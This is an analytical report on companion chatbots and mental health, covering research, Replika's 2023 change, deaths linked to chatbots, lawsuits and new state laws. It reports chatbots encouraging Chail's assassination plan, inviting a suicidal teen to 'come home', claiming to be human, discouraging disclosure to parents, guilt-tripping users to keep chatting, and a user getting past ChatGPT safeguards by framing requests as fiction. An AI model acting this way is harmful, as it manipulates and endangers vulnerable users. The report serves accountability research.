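Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, people who felt more emotionally isolated later used chatbots more for company, and people who increased such use felt more isolated four months later. Isolation and companion use seem to reinforce each other.

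However, the study measured emotional isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed up with the Character.AI users about a year later. Only 439 of 1,182 answered, and 108 of those had stopped using the app. Heavier use at the start had no significant direct link to wellbeing a year later, but it had a small indirect one, because heavy users tended to remain so, and heavy users at the follow-up reported lower wellbeing and less time with other people.

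The researchers interpret this as evidence that chatbots displace human contact. They may be right, but they measured later chatbot use, social contact and wellbeing in the same survey. Someone who became depressed that spring might have stopped seeing friends and started talking to a chatbot instead. The indirect links were also very small, at 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale where 1 would mean wellbeing moved fully in step with chatbot use.

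*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used Reddit posts to investigate whether companion use causes changes in mental health. Aalto University, which calls the work one of the first long-term causal studies, reports that Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. The paper's interviews with 18 active users weaken the causal claim, because many of them had turned to a companion during a period of loneliness, grief or a breakup. If the Replika users on Reddit did the same, their posts might have become gloomier even without the chatbot, and a comparison group is unlikely to match them on a recent breakup.

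The evidence suggests that loneliness leads to companion use more strongly than the reverse. A small harmful effect on heavy users is still quite plausible. A trial that asks volunteers to chat for ten minutes a day won't show what happens to people with few friends who spend three hours a night with a companion.

### Emotional dependence and Replika's 2023 change

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort so much that its absence causes distress or the chatbot displaces other support. Fondness alone is not dependence. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study of 149 people in which those who used assistants such as ChatGPT socially became more attached to them but not more dependent on them.

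Most people who try a companion for a study don't become dependent on it. Among participants who answered a survey four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, only 22% of the Replika group had used the app again, compared with 62% of the word-game group who had played their games again. But the participants hadn't chosen Replika, and dependence presumably develops mostly among people who seek out a companion and keep using it.

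When Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in February 2023, the reaction of existing users showed how strong that attachment can be. Companions that had been sexual partners for months began to deflect their users' advances. They kept the same names, faces and shared history, so some users felt as though a partner had suddenly gone cold or been replaced by someone else. Vice reported that month that users were describing grief and rejection, and that moderators of the main Replika forum had posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

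De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They found that the change led users to feel that their companion was no longer the same individual. This feeling predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the "new" companion. In further studies, users of AI companions expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing other products.

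The grief seems to have been real, but forum posts can't show how many users felt it or how long it lasted. Grief also doesn't prove harmful dependence, since people grieve for friends and pets without having relied on them too much. It would be more worrying if users had nobody else to turn to when the companion changed.

The episode also shows that a restriction meant to protect users can hurt them if it comes without warning. If Luka had announced and explained the change beforehand, users would at least not have thought that their partner had personally rejected them.

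### Who is at greater risk?

*The Rise of AI Companions* found that people with fewer close ties were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for company, and that they disclosed more about themselves. Using it for company was associated with low wellbeing, but the association was about equally strong however many close ties people had. These findings therefore don't show that companions harm isolated people more than others, and the title of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further than the data.

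The researchers also found that close ties were associated with a smaller benefit to wellbeing among intensive users, and suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the value of friendship. But the same statistic also means that intensive use was most strongly associated with higher wellbeing among people with few close ties, which gives little reason to think it was hurting them.

The evidence that companions give harmful replies to people with depression is stronger than the evidence that those replies leave them worse off. Juneja and Lomidze's simulated users with depression received many harmful replies from Replika. Guingrich and Graziano compared the 31 most vulnerable people in their Replika group with the other 47, based on mental health conditions, loneliness, low self-esteem and other factors. The vulnerable people reported no larger effects on their relationships, good or bad. But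 a group of 31 is too small to rule out serious harm to a few people, and a depressed person may not notice that a chatbot is encouraging them to withdraw.

Chatbots built to deliver therapy have been tested in more randomised trials than companion chatbots, and some of these trials report fewer symptoms of depression. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, treats this as stronger evidence, but only for structured therapy programs. A company that markets a companion using good results from a course of cognitive behavioural therapy is citing evidence about a different product. The review treats dependence and displacement as documented in some groups of users, but notes that their effect on the whole population has not yet been measured.

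People prone to psychosis have reason to be careful with companion chatbots. Someone who believes the neighbours are spying on them needs a listener who will gently question that belief, but Replika mostly agreed with the simulated users. The evidence that chatbots worsen real delusions comes mostly from individual cases and the chat logs of people who had already come to harm. These can show how a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but not how often this happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway.

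The public worries most about teenagers, but the trials described here recruited adults and university students, and the Character.AI surveys covered adults. In the 2025 survey of American teenagers, 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support, according to a review by De Freitas. That is a lot of young people, but the figure doesn't show whether they were harmed. The best evidence of risk to teenagers concerns what the apps expose them to, such as sexual advances that continue after a user says they are underage, which companies should stop without waiting for a wellbeing trial.

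A bad reply can do the most harm to people with suicidal thoughts, and they do confide in chatbots. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, 18% of the donated conversations with a high level of self-disclosure involved suicidal thoughts. Some of these users may have been speaking as a character in a role-play, but it would be reckless to design an app to assume so.

Companions may also help some of them. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, found that 3%, or about 30 people, credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. But the survey reached only people who were still using Replika and were well enough to respond, so it can't show whether the app prevents more suicides than it contributes to.

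### How companion apps answer a crisis

In *Chatbots and mental health* (2024), De Freitas and other researchers tested several companion apps with messages from users in distress. The apps often failed to recognise the distress or respond appropriately. They ran on much weaker language models than today's, so the results are a poor guide to how they respond now.

Newer tests suggest that the apps handle explicit statements better than hints. In the Sciences Po and BEUC test, Replika sent helpline numbers once the user confirmed having suicidal thoughts, but none of the apps that Brigham and colleagues tried reacted to "im depressed". Not reacting may be reasonable, because millions of people say they are depressed without being in danger, and many would stop using an app that responded with a hotline number.

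The difficult cases fall between these two. A user might say that everyone would be better off without them, give away a pet, or ask a character in a story whether dying hurts. An app can pass a test that uses the word "suicide" but still respond badly to users who don't use the word. Juneja and Lomidze found that Replika tended to agree with users in danger, which is worrying in these cases.

A helpline number also helps only to a limited extent. It gives the user somewhere to go, but the conversation has hardly changed if the companion then resumes flirting. Ending the chat, as My AI did, is no better. A companion would do better to keep talking with the user, ask directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves, and help them contact a particular person that night.

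## What happened in the suicides and self-harm linked to chatbots?

Families, journalists and prosecutors have linked a growing number of deaths and injuries to chatbots. In some cases, the person had become deeply attached to a character. The chat logs are the best evidence, but the public has usually seen only the parts that a family, a lawyer or a reporter chose to publish. Lawsuits add the family's account, which the company usually disputes. Courts have decided very little, and of the six cases in which attachment seems most important, only the criminal case of Jaswant Singh Chail ended with a judge's findings about what happened.

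### Replika and the attack on Windsor Castle

On Christmas Day 2021, Chail, who was 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told police he had come to kill the Queen. They arrested him before he hurt anyone. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, his Replika girlfriend.

Prosecutors read some of the messages in court. When Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. When he asked whether he could reach the Queen at Windsor, it assured him that he could. Zhang and colleagues would call Replika an "enabler" here, because it encouraged a plan that was Chail's own.

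Chail pleaded guilty, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, starting in a secure psychiatric hospital. The judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic but found that he had thought about killing before then. Chail had also applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family before he created Sarai. He therefore didn't get the idea from Replika, though the chatbot may well have strengthened his resolve. Replika's maker, Luka, was not on trial, so the court did not have to decide whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without Sarai.

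### A death in Belgium

In early 2023, a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversation with Eliza, a character on the Chai app. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. His widow gave the chat logs to the Belgian newspaper La Libre, which did not publish his real name.

The published extracts show Eliza going along with the idea that he might sacrifice himself if AI would save the planet. The chatbot asked him, "If you wanted to die, why didn't you do it sooner?" It also promised that they would live together in paradise. His widow believes he would still be alive if he had never talked to Eliza.

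Chai's founders responded by adding a supportive message beneath conversations about suicide. When reporters at Vice tested the app afterwards, it still gave harmful answers. One founder told Vice that it would be wrong to blame the free language model behind Chai's chatbot, because Chai's own work had made it "more emotional, fun and engaging". That statement fits the company's paper from the same year about training for longer conversations, but it doesn't show that the training produced Eliza's replies to this man. The case does not seem to have reached a court, so nobody has tested the widow's belief against the full logs or his medical history.

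### Juliana Peralta and Sewell Setzer

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. She had confided in a Character.AI character called Hero, based on a video game. Her parents had never heard of the app until police examined her phone.

Her parents told the television programme 60 Minutes that she had mentioned feeling suicidal to Hero 55 times and that the app never directed her to any source of help. In one log quoted in their lawsuit, Hero told her not to think that way and said that they would work through it together. An adult friend might write the same thing, but would presumably also call her parents. The family also alleges that other characters drew her into sexual conversations.

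Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) gives her account of his last ten months, which the judge had to assume was true at that stage of the case.

Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023 and mostly talked to characters from Game of Thrones, especially Daenerys Targaryen. Within a couple of months he had withdrawn to his bedroom and left the school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without Daenerys. He later paid for the premium version. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media, unaware that he was using the app. On 23 February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and exchanged his last messages with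 the Daenerys chatbot. He promised to come home to her, and the chatbot asked him to do so as soon as possible. When he asked what she would think if he came home right then, the chatbot replied, "please do my sweet king". He died shortly afterwards.

When it produced those words, the language model was probably continuing a love story in which a man was returning to his queen. Earlier messages published by the New York Times support this reading. When Sewell wrote that he thought about killing himself, Daenerys said that she wouldn't let him hurt himself. So the character resisted an explicit statement but welcomed a hint, much as testers have found with other companion apps. The app should have treated later hints differently after the explicit statement, but nothing in the published logs suggests that it did.

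In one exchange in the logs, Sewell wrote that the world was cruel but that he would keep living for Daenerys. She then asked him to stay faithful and ignore the romantic interest of other women. The relationship may have given him a reason to stay alive for a while, but it also gave him less incentive to look for others.

In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed her son, Sewell, and that the platform had no way to protect him or alert an adult. She attached sexual messages from several characters. Character.AI had told reporters in 2024 that Sewell had rewritten some of the characters' replies, including the most explicit ones. Users could edit replies on the app, so this is possible, but it would not explain the final exchange or the lack of a crisis response.

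A court could have settled this from the full records, but Garcia said the company claimed that Sewell's last messages were trade secrets. She had not read them, though her lawyers had.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. She claimed, among other things, that the app was a defective product and that the company had been negligent and had failed to warn parents of the dangers. Google was involved indirectly, by supplying the company with computing power and rehiring the founders in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

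The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case before trial. They mainly argued that the First Amendment protects what the chatbots write and that an app is not a "product" in the legal sense. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let almost all of the case continue. She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports.

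In the ruling that Garcia attached to her testimony, Judge Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech. Many news stories overstated this as a ruling that the First Amendment does not protect chatbot output. Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, and she wanted it to explain how they were alike. It could have returned with a better argument later.

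On the second question, Conway ruled that Garcia could treat Character.AI as a product where her claims concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas the characters expressed. Conway also allowed the claims that Google had supplied a component of the product and had knowingly helped to distribute it. Google denied both claims.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks the ruling is badly wrong. He argues that words strung together are plainly speech, whoever or whatever produced them. He also rejects the distinction between design and content, arguing that nobody can explain what is wrong with an app's design without discussing what the app shows its users. The free-speech group FIRE made a similar case in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), urging the judge to let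 a higher court consider the question immediately.

Goldman is right that the line is blurry. Sewell's last exchange was harmful because of what the character wrote. But some of Garcia's complaints would apply whatever the characters wrote. An app can check ages, let parents see how long a child spends on it, or interrupt a conversation after a mention of suicide without a court having to decide which ideas a character may express.

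Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before any higher court had ruled on the question. The judge then dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Four other families settled at the same time. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) lists cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. Kang (2026), in *Google, Character.AI To Settle Suicide, Violent Content Suits*, reports that the cases include two teenagers' suicides, evidently Sewell's and Juliana's.

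The parties did not publish the settlement terms. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlement did not establish that Character.AI caused Sewell's death. Garcia's case did show that a family can get this kind of claim past a motion to dismiss, at least before one federal judge.

### Kentucky's lawsuit

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders in January 2026. The suit accuses the company of misleading the public about its app's safety and collecting children's data without their parents' consent, so he did not have to prove that the app caused anyone's death. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,000 for each wilful violation.

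The January version of the lawsuit had many specific allegations blacked out, but Coleman filed an unredacted version in October 2026. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes several conversations from 2025. One character insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended a dangerous way to lose weight. Another encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. In March 2025 someone complained to the company's help centre about a character that had urged them to kill themselves and called them "just a kid who have mental illness".

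If these transcripts are accurate, they are in one respect more damaging than Sewell's final exchange, because nobody could mistake them for a love story. They also date from after Garcia's lawsuit, when the company knew that a child had died. The complaint to the help centre would show that the company received a specific warning.

But Kentucky has not explained how the conversations came about. The users may have been people in distress, investigators testing the app, or people role-playing with a character written to be cruel. The state alleges that some of them were children but doesn't give everyone's age. Oberoi, a reporter, tried to reproduce the behaviour in 2026 and couldn't. One reporter's failed attempt is weak evidence of what the app did in 2025, because the company had since added safeguards.

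Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy a few days after the unredacted filing. A bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits, but states can usually continue to enforce consumer protection law. Any penalty may be hard to collect, because it would compete with the company's other debts. Several other states began investigating after Garcia sued, and *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) reports that they found "potential" violations of consumer and privacy law. As of early December, no court had ruled on Kentucky's allegations.

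### Meta's "Big sis Billie" and Google's Gemini

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey, had survived a stroke years earlier and had recently had episodes of confusion. In March 2025 he set out for New York to meet Big sis Billie, a flirtatious character that Meta had created for its Messenger app. He fell while hurrying for a train and died of his injuries three days later.

His family gave the conversation, about a thousand words long, to Reuters. Billie repeatedly assured him that she was real, although labels in the app identified the messages as AI-generated. The character also invited him to visit and gave him an address. His wife and daughter had tried to stop him from leaving. Meta declined to comment on his death, and his family's account has not led to any court decision.

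Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025 after about two months of conversations with Google's Gemini. His father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that Gemini played a conscious AI who was his son's wife and needed to be freed from captivity. According to the lawsuit, Gemini sent Gavalas on armed missions, including one near Miami International Airport that could have killed many people, and finally presented his death as a way for the couple to be together.

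Google answered that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can give a hotline number in one message and return to the story in the next. A man who believed that federal agents were hunting him and his wife might well have seen the hotline message as part of the plot. Someone with the full logs could check whether Gemini ever stopped playing his wife for long. The case has not gone to trial.

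Wongbandue used Billie, a chatbot Meta had built into an ordinary messaging app, and Gavalas used Gemini, a general-purpose assistant. Neither man was using a product sold mainly as a companion.

### How Raine v. OpenAI differs

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and began confiding in it two months later. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the case is ongoing.

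Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT, though not playing a girlfriend or fictional character, fostered a kind of attachment by presenting itself as the one who really understood him and discouraging him from telling his mother how he felt. Their most serious allegation is that it gave him practical information and helped him plan. That would be a failure in how the chatbot answers questions, and making it less affectionate would not prevent it.

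OpenAI replies that Adam had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, that he found information elsewhere, and that he got around its safeguards by claiming to be writing about a character. It also counted more than 100 times that ChatGPT directed him to help. Juliana's parents, by contrast, say they found no referrals. If OpenAI's count is right, the weakness was that ChatGPT could repeatedly advise Adam to seek help and still answer his next question.

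AI assistants now face more lawsuits than companion apps do, and some of those suits concern drug use or medical advice rather than romance. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children, seeking penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

### What the attachment cases have in common

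| Person | Length of use | What other people knew | The persona | Response to danger | Illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chail | A few weeks, over 5,000 messages | Not reported | A girlfriend who said she loved him | Encouraged his plan | Psychosis |
| Belgian man | Six weeks | His wife knew he used it | Promised a life together in paradise | Asked why he had waited | Severe anxiety |
| Juliana Peralta | About three months | Her parents had not heard of the app | A loyal friend | Comforted her, but no referral, according to her parents | Unclear |
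| Sewell Setzer | Ten months | His therapist was unaware of the app | A lover who asked him to be faithful | Objected to a plain statement, welcomed a hint | Anxiety and a mood disorder |
| Wongbandue | About a thousand words in all | He hid whom he was visiting | A woman who claimed to be real | Invited him despite his frailty | Earlier stroke, confusion |
| Gavalas | About two months | Not reported | A captive wife | Hotline referrals, according to Google | Unclear |

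The most consistent feature is a persona that claims affection. Five of the six personas were romantic, and the sixth, Hero, offered Juliana loyalty. Long daily use is also common, but Wongbandue's brief conversation shows that harm can occur without it, at least to someone already confused about what is real.

Secrecy is harder to interpret. It could be common in these cases because it is dangerous, or because most people's chats are private and teenagers hide many things from their parents. It could also be common because a family that finds the chats in time may prevent a death, and then there is no lawsuit or news report.

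Sewell's therapist diagnosed him after he had been using Character.AI for months, so we can't tell from the diagnosis whether he was ill before he started. His mother believes the app made him worse. Companies tend to cite a user's illness as the real cause of a death, but in law this often doesn't excuse them. A company that sells companionship should expect some fragile customers, and under a long-standing rule in both American and English law, someone who wrongfully injures an unusually fragile person is still responsible for the full injury.

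### Can these cases show what caused a death?

A chatbot contributed to a death if it helped bring the death about, and it was necessary if the person would have lived without the chatbot. People often go from claiming that a chatbot contributed to claiming that it was necessary, but the evidence that it was necessary is much weaker.

A chatbot was most clearly a necessary cause in the one accident. Wongbandue was going to New York because Billie had invited him, and without the invitation he would almost certainly not have been running for the train when he fell. Meta could still argue that it could not have foreseen the fall.

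Suicide usually has several causes, and most people with the same troubles survive them. Sewell was anxious, was doing badly at school and had just lost his phone. The character's last message came moments before his death, so it is reasonable to think it contributed. But he had already promised to come to her, and nobody can know what he would have done if she had refused, or if he had not found the phone that evening. The Belgian widow's certainty is understandable, and she knew her husband far better than any outsider, but she could not know how those six weeks would have gone without Eliza.

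The answer also depends on whether "without the chatbot" means that Sewell never had the app, that he had a less affectionate version, or that the app alerted his mother the first time he mentioned suicide. The third comparison is probably the most useful. Garcia's claim about the missing warning depended on it, since she argued that if she had known the dangers, she would have kept Sewell off the app and looked for other help. A company can be at fault for missing a chance to save someone even if its chatbot never made that person suicidal.

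Individual cases don't show how often chatbots contribute to suicide, because of how they become public. A family has to find the chat logs, see something disturbing in them, and approach a lawyer or reporter, who will take the most striking cases. This leaves out deaths in which no one found the chats. It also leaves out people whom a chatbot helped to stay alive, such as the students who credited Replika with halting their suicidal thoughts, because they have no grounds to sue.

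Popular apps will also have users who die by suicide even if the apps are harmless. Suppose an app has 2 million American teenagers as users, and that 6 in every 100,000 would die by suicide in a year anyway, which is roughly the national rate for that age. The expected number of deaths is

$$2{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{6}{100{,}000} = 120$$

Many of those teenagers would have talked to a character about how they felt, and some of the logs would look terrible. One would therefore expect a handful of tragic cases whether the app was harmless or dangerous. If the app raised the risk by 20%, there would be 144 deaths instead of 120, and nobody could identify the extra 24 from news reports.

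The same numbers show why a general risk doesn't settle an individual case. If $R$ is the risk among users divided by the risk among similar people who don't use the app, then the share of users' deaths that would not otherwise have happened is roughly

$$\frac{R-1}{R}$$

If the app raises the risk by 20%, $R$ is 1.2 and the share is about 17%. The share reaches one half only when the app doubles the risk. Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so a family relying on statistics alone would need to show that the app at least doubled the risk. Nobody has measured $R$ for any companion app. It could be close to 1 for most users and far higher for a few who are ill, isolated and in love with a character.

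Chat logs can't supply the missing statistics, but they can show that the chance a chatbot harmed a particular user was well above or below average. That chance is higher for a user whose chatbot spent weeks presenting death as a reunion than for one who mentioned a chatbot once in passing. Logs are also strong evidence of what a company's product did. Eliza's question to the Belgian man was indefensible whether or not it changed what he did next, and so was the lack of any referral for a 13-year-old who repeatedly talked about suicide.

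Better evidence would come from comparing the chats of users who died with those of similar users who did not, ideally matched on their mental health before they started using the app. Researchers would need the companies' records and a way to link them to death records, with strict protection for everyone involved. Getting those records may soon become harder at Character.AI. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the sale includes users' accounts and chats. The states have good reason to want tight limits on who may receive the chats, especially those of minors. But deleting the children's conversations to protect their privacy would also destroy much of the evidence about what the characters told them.

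## What have lawmakers, regulators and companies changed, and does it work?

The first American laws written for companion chatbots took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists chatbot laws in 15 states by late August 2026. The state laws in force mostly require companies to tell users they are talking to software and to refer suicidal users to help. Rules on how a chatbot may behave toward users mainly protect minors, and the most detailed ones take effect in 2027, so nobody knows yet whether they work.

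| Law | Whom it protects | Main duties | Start | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | All users | Reminders that the companion is an AI; suicide protocol | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Notice, suicide protocol, break reminders for minors | 1 January 2026 | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
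| Oregon SB 1546 | All users, with extra rules for likely minors | The same, plus limits on manipulating minors | 1 January 2027 | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Washington HB 2225 | All users, with extra rules for minors | The same without break reminders, plus wider limits on manipulating minors | 1 January 2027 | Lawsuits under consumer protection law |
| New York S9051 | Minors, and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked | Ban on 12 "unsafe" features | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
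| California SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Minors, and everyone if the company doesn't check ages | Crisis response, time limits, limits on romance and flattery | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Prosecutors, up to $15,000 per affected child; families can sue for actual harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Everyone | Ban on manipulation likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 | National regulators, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

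The state laws apply to the "operator", the company that makes the chatbot available, even if a user wrote the character. The laws differ in which chatbots they cover. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, explains that California and Washington base coverage on whether a chatbot can sustain a humanlike relationship, a test that general-purpose assistants may meet. Oregon's law applies only if the chatbot also asks unprompted questions about emotional topics, so a company could avoid the law by removing those questions.

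### Telling users that it's a machine

California's SB 243 requires a notice that a companion chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. For known minors, it also requires a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025). New York, Colorado, Iowa and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for users of any age, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbots to make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious.

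These notices help people who are confused about what they are talking to, but most companion users already know they are talking to an AI. The woman whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide knew the companion wasn't real, but the threat still frightened her. A three-hour timer also doesn't help someone who chats for twenty minutes at a time, six times a day. Gluck points out that California's law doesn't say how long a user must pause before the timer restarts.

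Users may also believe the character over the label. Messenger labelled Big sis Billie's messages as AI-generated, but the chatbot told Thongbue Wongbandue that it was real. Washington will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop companions from claiming to be human, which addresses the problem more directly than another label would.

A month after New York's law took effect, fewer than half of the apps that Brigham and colleagues tried displayed a disclaimer. The law protects users in New York, and the researchers tested the apps elsewhere, so this figure doesn't show how many apps comply.

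### Responding to a crisis

California and New York prohibit companies from offering an AI companion without a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service. Mitrani reports in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. California also requires companies to publish their protocols and, from July 2027, to report each year how many referrals they made.

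That number will be hard to interpret. A company could report more referrals because its filter improved, because more of its users were in danger, or because it started sending a hotline number to anyone who typed "depressed". OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. Oregon's law addresses the problem more directly by requiring further intervention when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, but it doesn't define that intervention.

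California's new law, SB 1119, is named after Adam. Lecher (2026) says in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires less. When a threat is credible and imminent, the company must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. It must also notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It must keep the relevant chats for at least three years, which would preserve some of the evidence that researchers and families now struggle to obtain.

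New York's new law could make it harder for companion chatbots to recognize that a minor may be suicidal. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars companions from using information about a minor's mental health that the minor shared more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. This is presumably meant to stop a chatbot from using a teenager's secrets to deepen the relationship. But if a boy says on Monday that he wants to die and on Tuesday that he is "coming home", the app can't interpret the second message correctly without the first. California's limits on memory make an exception for information needed to keep the child safe. New York's attorney general, who can write detailed rules under the law, should try to add a similar exception.

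### Protecting minors

SB 243's rules for minors apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, so a company that never asks users' ages can largely avoid them. Oregon's rules apply when the company has "reason to believe" that a user is a minor. The newest laws in New York and California require companies to either check ages or treat every user as a child.

New York won't accept a user's own claim to be an adult. Companies must offer more than one way to prove age, and at least one must either avoid government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company. They must normally delete the information immediately after checking age. California relies first on an age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store. This is less intrusive, but it will fail when a child uses a device that an adult set up for their own use.

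Under SB 1119, a child's companion chatbot must by default have no lasting memory, send no push notifications, and stop after one hour of continuous use or two hours in a day. Only a parent can change these settings. For children, the notification rule would stop messages like the one asking a Character.AI user why she was with a person. Each company's time limit covers only its own chatbots, so a teenager who reaches it can switch to another app.

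SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special rules for users known to be minors. The deletion would normally take effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement duties don't start until 1 July 2027. Unless another law covers those six months, Californian children will have less protection during them than they had in 2026.

The law's independent audits won't cover most companion companies for years. They start in 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI expected about a tenth of that revenue in 2025. Until the exemption ends, the audits will mainly cover general-purpose assistants from the largest companies. The exemption partly addresses a complaint from the American Innovators Network, recorded in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, that the bill would impose disproportionate costs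 on startups.

By late August 2026, the US House had passed the KIDS Act, and Senate committees had approved two other bills that cover chatbots, the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act. None appears to have become law since.

Italy acted earlier, using privacy law. Its data protection authority issued an order against Replika in 2023 and fined the app's developer, Luka, €5 million in April 2025. It found that Luka had no proper legal basis for using people's data and no age checks, although the company claimed to exclude minors. It also found that the age check Luka had since added was inadequate. The fine didn't address whether Replika manipulated its users.

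Character.AI made the most drastic product change by ending open-ended chat for under-18s. It announced the decision in October 2025, first limited them to two hours of chat a day, and removed the feature for them in late November. Teenagers could still use other features, such as guided stories. The company estimates users' ages with its own software and an outside verification service.

Its earlier, milder measures had not worked well. They included a separate model for teenagers, a notice after an hour of use, and weekly emails telling parents how long their child had chatted and with which characters. In 2025 two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had adults chat for 50 hours on accounts registered to children. The groups recorded 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The testers were looking for harmful interactions, so ordinary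 teenagers probably had fewer of them, but a teenager who looked for them could clearly have found them.

There seems to be no comparable public test of the ban. Adults can't easily run one, because age-estimation software may correctly recognise them as adults. It is also unclear how many teenagers stopped using companions and how many moved to apps that accept whatever age a user enters.

Parental controls can be easy to bypass. When OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in September 2025, a Washington Post columnist got round them within minutes by signing out and opening a new account. Such controls can still help a family that has agreed on rules, or slow down a younger child, but they would have done little for parents who, like Juliana Peralta's, had never heard of the app.

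### Limits on manipulation

From January 2027, Oregon's law will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from answering a minor's goodbye with "simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment", or otherwise trying to arouse guilt or sympathy. Washington has a similar rule and also bans encouraging minors to rely exclusively on the chatbot, keep secrets from their parents, or spend money to maintain the relationship. Mondaq's *Washington's new AI companion chatbot law* reports that courts there can triple a user's damages, up to $25,000.

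Both rules clearly cover "Please don't leave, I need you!" But the line that kept people chatting longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Oregon's ban on messages of guilt and distress seems to allow this line because it expresses no distress and asks for no sympathy. Washington also bans statements "designed to discourage taking breaks", and California will ban discouraging a child from taking breaks. A court might apply either ban to the line, although a company could argue under Washington's rule that the model wrote it and nobody designed it.

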